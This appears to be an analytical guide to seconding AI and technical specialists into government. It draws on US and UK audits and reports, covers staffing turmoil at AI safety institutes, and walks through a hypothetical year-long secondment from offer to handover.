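The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied IPA assignments in *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022). It chose four agencies that it expected to use the Act often: the Defense and Energy departments, the General Services Administration and NASA. GAO interviewed officials, read 53 agreements and counted new assignments. At least 519 outsiders started one between the 2016 and 2020 fiscal years, but they made up less than 1 per cent of these agencies' civilian staff in any year.

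Officials told GAO that assignments were quicker to arrange than ordinary hires and gave their agencies skills that were otherwise hard to get. DARPA officials said a project involving an AI programme manager on assignment had led to major innovations in voice recognition.

These are the views of agencies that had chosen to borrow people. The agreements record what people were supposed to do, which may differ from what they did. The study is better evidence of why agencies rarely use the Act. Many managers do not know it exists. Some candidates turned down the Energy Department because of restrictions on what they could do afterwards, and DARPA considered its own salary cap one of the biggest barriers. GAO also found that OPM's records were too incomplete to show how often the Act was used across government. OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix this.

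The National Science Foundation (NSF) borrows far more people than most agencies, so their cost is easier to measure. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) compared 184 full-time assignees with permanent employees in similar jobs. Together, the assignees cost about $6.7 million more per year.

| Reason for the extra cost | Average per assignee, per year |
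|---|---|
| Higher salaries | $16,420 |
| Living expenses near NSF | $7,819 |
| Travel to continue their own research | $5,856 |
| Higher benefits | $4,278 |
| Replacing lost consulting income | $1,836 |
| State tax | $239 |
| **Total** | **$36,448** |

This is about 18 per cent more than the average salary and benefits of a comparable permanent employee. The salary figure may be too high, because the auditors added the extra pay of assignees who earned more than the average permanent employee but subtracted nothing for those who earned less. But the total also leaves out the work of recruiting a replacement every few years. NSF let assignees spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research as well, and 93 per cent took part. Someone who used all 50 days would have been away from NSF's work for about a fifth of the year.

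According to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018), assignees made up about 12 per cent of NSF's staff and 17 per cent of its staff costs over the previous decade. GAO accepted that they brought new ideas and expertise, but found that NSF had made nobody responsible for measuring their effect. It recommended that NSF evaluate what assignees contributed to its results, which NSF had not fully done by May 2021.

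In *Review of Selected Agencies' Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignments* (1983), GAO auditors judged that 66 of 436 assignments did not split the costs appropriately. In 20 of those, the agency had paid more than the benefits justified.

The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF’s Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) reports that assignees held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory posts in October 2024. They managed 197 people directly and another 827 indirectly. Yet OPM had ruled in July 2022 that assignees could not appraise or discipline staff. NSF agreed to comply, which would mean changing agreements that people had already signed. Someone who accepts an assignment because it comes with a team could therefore lose the team halfway through.

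### What fellowship figures can show

Fellowship programmes often publish what their alumni do next. TechCongress, for example, reports that 35 of its 123 fellows became congressional staff, so some offices do find the money to keep a fellow. But people who leave an industry job for a fellowship already want to work in policy, and some of the 35 would have reached Congress another way. The figure also doesn't measure whether any of them improved a bill.

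A stronger evaluation would compare fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place. TechCongress already scores its applications, so it could follow for five years the applicants just above and below the cut-off. With 15 placements a year, it would have to combine several intakes to get a reliable answer. AAAS has been placing scientists since 1973, so it may have enough former applicants to do this sooner.

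That comparison would still measure careers. To measure an effect on policy, an evaluator would need to read drafts from before and after a fellow joined, then ask colleagues which changes the fellow made and whether anyone else would have made them. Applicants can more simply ask a programme to introduce them to one fellow who stayed in policy and one who left.

### Why outside recruits leave the British civil service

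The main British studies cover outsiders who took senior civil service jobs. Few were secondees, but the studies help explain why capable people get frustrated and leave. The Cabinet Office commissioned one from Catherine Baxendale, a human resources consultant. Her report, *How to Best Attract, Induct and Retain Talent* (2014), combined staff data with interviews, focus groups and a questionnaire.

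People recruited from outside made up 24 per cent of the senior civil service but 46 per cent of resignations from it. Their resignation rate was 7.6 per cent, against 2.6 per cent for people promoted from within. The rate was 13.7 per cent for outside recruits in the top 200 jobs. These figures exclude contracts that ended on schedule, so short contracts alone do not explain the difference.

Outsiders with top performance ratings resigned from the civil service slightly more often than those with low ratings, at 5.3 against 4.2 per cent, though Baxendale warned that the sample was very small. Both rates are below the average for all outsiders, so those with middling ratings or none must have resigned more often than either group.

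Many people told Baxendale that their induction was poor or that they never had one. One arrived to find no desk, no phone and the previous person still in the job. Others said colleagues agreed to changes and then did nothing. One person complained that outsiders were hired to change things and then punished when they tried. Some people also left because of low pay.

Exit interviews were not the norm, so Baxendale relied on people who were willing to talk, and those with grievances may have been more willing. But the civil service's own staff survey was consistent with their accounts. Engagement was 63 per cent among recent outside recruits at senior level and 73 per cent among their internal colleagues. Three years later, Baxendale told MPs that the civil service had not prioritised the changes (Rutter, 2017, *Civil service ‘failed to prioritise’ reforms to external recruitment*).

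Urban and Thomas (2022) described many of the same problems in *Opening up*, which drew on interviews and two roundtables for the Institute for Government. They thought the biggest barrier to recruiting specialists was that too few senior jobs let them do specialist work. One interviewee said a chief scientific adviser could end up managing a thousand people. Specialists also worried that ministers would ignore their advice and that the public would then associate them with the result. Lord Maude, a former Cabinet Office minister, called the way the civil service treats outsiders "tissue rejection".

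Neither study tested whether outsiders improved policy while they were there. Their findings on induction are the most useful for secondees, because two wasted months are a sixth of a one-year secondment, whereas a permanent recruit has time to recover. Urban and Thomas recommend giving outside recruits an experienced mentor and letting senior ones shadow an official for two to four weeks before they start, and a secondee can ask for both.

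### What happened at the AI institutes

Specialists at Britain's AISI have tested leading models for dangerous abilities, and their evidence reaches the top of government. In November, the Prime Minister read MPs part of a letter from AISI's directors. This influence over what a leader knows and says has not yet led to a law requiring companies to give AISI their models, and AISI lost access to new ones for 17 days in September.

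AISI's early leaders mostly stayed long enough to see their work through. Jade Leung was chief technology officer for almost three years and still advises AISI part-time. Ollie Ilott, a former director, now runs the AI Taskforce, so government kept what he had learned. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, left to co-found a research organisation.

It is harder to tell how long technical staff stay. The Civil Service Commission's lists show who joined by exception at senior pay, but not who completed their two years. Retention will be easier to judge from April 2027, when the first contracts on the 2025 list reach their 24-month limit.

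AISI's American counterpart, the AI safety institute at NIST, has been much less stable. On its first day in January 2025, the Trump administration froze federal hiring for 90 days, and it later extended the freeze to October. In February it told agencies to dismiss most employees who were still on probation, which normally lasts one or two years. Roughly 25,000 federal employees lost their jobs. New teams such as the institute were especially exposed because most of their staff were recent hires. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had directed the dismissals unlawfully, but did not order agencies to give people their jobs back.

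People on an IPA detail were not on federal probation and had a job to return to if an agency ended their assignment. These are good reasons for someone joining a new federal team to prefer a detail to a federal job.

The institute, now called CAISSI, hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials pushed out the director, Collin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. If so, someone can lose a government job because of a past employer even if they have dealt with every legal conflict of interest.

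Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Someone who started a one-year placement at CAISI at the beginning of April would have worked under at least three heads by the end of July. CAISI still had no permanent head in early November.

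Reporting lines were also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House because CAISSI's parent department, Commerce, was not coordinating well with it. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

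CAISSI had also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Critics of the new arrangement fear the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think the arrangement could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

How much a placed researcher would have lost depends on why they came. Those who wanted to publish evidence about dangerous models could no longer do so, but those who wanted to advise political appointees may have had a better chance than before, as long as their own manager was among those moving closer to the White House.

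### Signs that a placement is failing

Problems usually show early, while there is still time to do something about them.

| Problem | Early sign | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| No senior sponsor | The manager's boss cannot say what the project is for | Ask for 20 minutes with the boss and agree which decision the work will inform |
| Late clearance | Two weeks after the offer, nobody has sent the vetting forms | Find out who is responsible and agree on unclassified work to begin with |
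| Vague project | In week three, the only objective is to "provide AI expertise" | Write a one-page plan and ask the manager to correct it |
| Exclusion from decisions | Drafts arrive after the minister or appointee has approved them | Ask to join the meeting where the drafting starts |
| Change of minister or administration | The new leader's list of priorities leaves out the project | Explain how the work helps with something on the list |
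| No post to return to | The home employer advertises the old job as permanent | Get the return terms confirmed in writing |
| Knowledge leaves with the person | Colleagues send every technical question to them | Choose a colleague to train |

One of these signs may only mean that the department is busy, but two or three together are more worrying, especially if the manager agrees there is a problem and nothing changes for a month.

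Late clearance is often the most expensive problem. Suppose a one-year secondee costs £150,000 and can do only unclassified work until they get the higher clearance their main project requires. If the clearance takes four months, the main project gets eight months of work, at £18,750 a month instead of £12,500. The delay may be nobody's fault, but sometimes it happens because offices don't communicate. The NSF Office of Inspector General found that the offices vetting IPA assignees did not always coordinate or communicate effectively.

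Exclusion is harder to notice, because colleagues can be friendly and still leave someone out of important meetings. A whole organisation can also be left out. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of software vulnerabilities. The Commerce Department took part, but the announcement did not mention the department's AI testing centre, according to Сизов. A researcher placed at the centre to work on AI and cybersecurity would have had good reason to ask whether they should be working elsewhere.

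Someone on a placement can do little about an election or a reshuffle, but their project is more likely to survive if it has a sponsor among the permanent officials as well as a political one. It also helps to finish something useful in the first few months, because a new minister is less likely to cancel a test that departments already use than one that is only planned.

A team is at particular risk of losing knowledge when a placement goes well. If a researcher answers every question within an hour, colleagues have no reason to learn the subject themselves. They may not notice the gap in their knowledge until the researcher has left and a company challenges one of the results.

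### Running a placement from offer to handover

Suppose an independent evaluator in London offers to lend a researcher to a central government team for a year from 1 March 2027. The team has to decide which safety tests an AI model must pass before departments can buy it. The researcher will work there full-time and needs SC clearance.

**Before accepting.** The researcher should speak to the manager, to someone more senior and, if possible, to the last outsider who worked there. Useful questions include:

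- What do you expect to decide this year, and who will make the decision?
- Who wants this work done, apart from the person hiring me?
- Will I help write the first draft or comment on a finished one?
- What can I work on before my clearance arrives?
- What happened to the last secondee's work after they left?
- Who will take over mine?

In this example, the manager expects to publish the tests in the autumn and says the director will approve them. But nobody has thought about who will update the tests when new models come out. The researcher accepts on condition that a permanent official joins the project by September. They also ask for the right to give a month's notice, because the standard civil service agreement gives that right only to the two organisations.

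The researcher's aims for the first 90 days should be small enough to achieve by the end of May. In March they meet the people who buy AI systems, read a few recent contracts and agree a one-page plan with the manager. In April they try two possible tests on a model that a department already uses. In May they circulate a short draft, including what the tests would miss, and ask a lawyer and a buyer to find problems with it.

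Secondees start a record of decisions, which they keep on the department's systems because some of it will be confidential. Each entry gives a draft's old wording, its new wording and who could confirm why it changed. They leave out meetings attended and papers written, because a secondee can do plenty of both without affecting anything.

At the midpoint of the secondment, at the start of September, the researcher and the manager review the record. Suppose the draft policy now contains four tests. AISI had already recommended two of them, so the department would probably have adopted those anyway. The researcher proposed the other two, and the lawyer confirms that nobody else had suggested them. The secondment has therefore made a difference, but a CV saying the researcher "wrote the government's AI tests" would overstate it.

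The director who supported the project moved to another department in July, and the new director has not mentioned it. The researcher asks the manager to arrange a meeting and learns within two weeks that the new director wants to publish in November.

If the director had cancelled the project and offered nothing comparable, the researcher would have had good reason to give notice and go back to the evaluator. Other grounds for leaving include:

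- nobody with the power to decide has read any of the work
- the department wants to use the researcher's name to support a claim that the tests do not justify
- the clearance still has not arrived and the remaining work does not need a specialist.

Boredom or one lost argument is not enough, since most policy work involves both.

An extension needs a reason as specific as the original project. Suppose the first department to use the tests will not buy a model until April 2028, two months after the secondment ends. The researcher could ask to stay until the end of May to help with that purchase and correct any mistakes in the tests. This would keep the secondment under two years. They should ask by the end of November, once the evaluator has agreed. If the permanent official can already handle the purchase, the researcher should return to their employer as planned.

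The permanent official in this example joined in September and can take over the work, so the researcher does not extend the placement. In December the researcher starts writing down how to run each test, which options the team rejected and why, and what would make the results unreliable. In January the official runs all four tests alone while the researcher watches. The official gets stuck on one because the instructions leave out a step, and the researcher has a month left to fix them.

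In February the researcher introduces the official to outside experts who can help later, returns the department's documents, and agrees what they may say publicly about the work. They also write the evaluator a short account of what they learned, without confidential material, so that it benefits from the secondment.

The secondment ends on 29 February 2028. Six months later, the researcher asks the official whether departments still use the tests and whether any supplier has changed a model to pass one. If departments have stopped using the tests, the evaluator should find out why before it lends the team anyone else.
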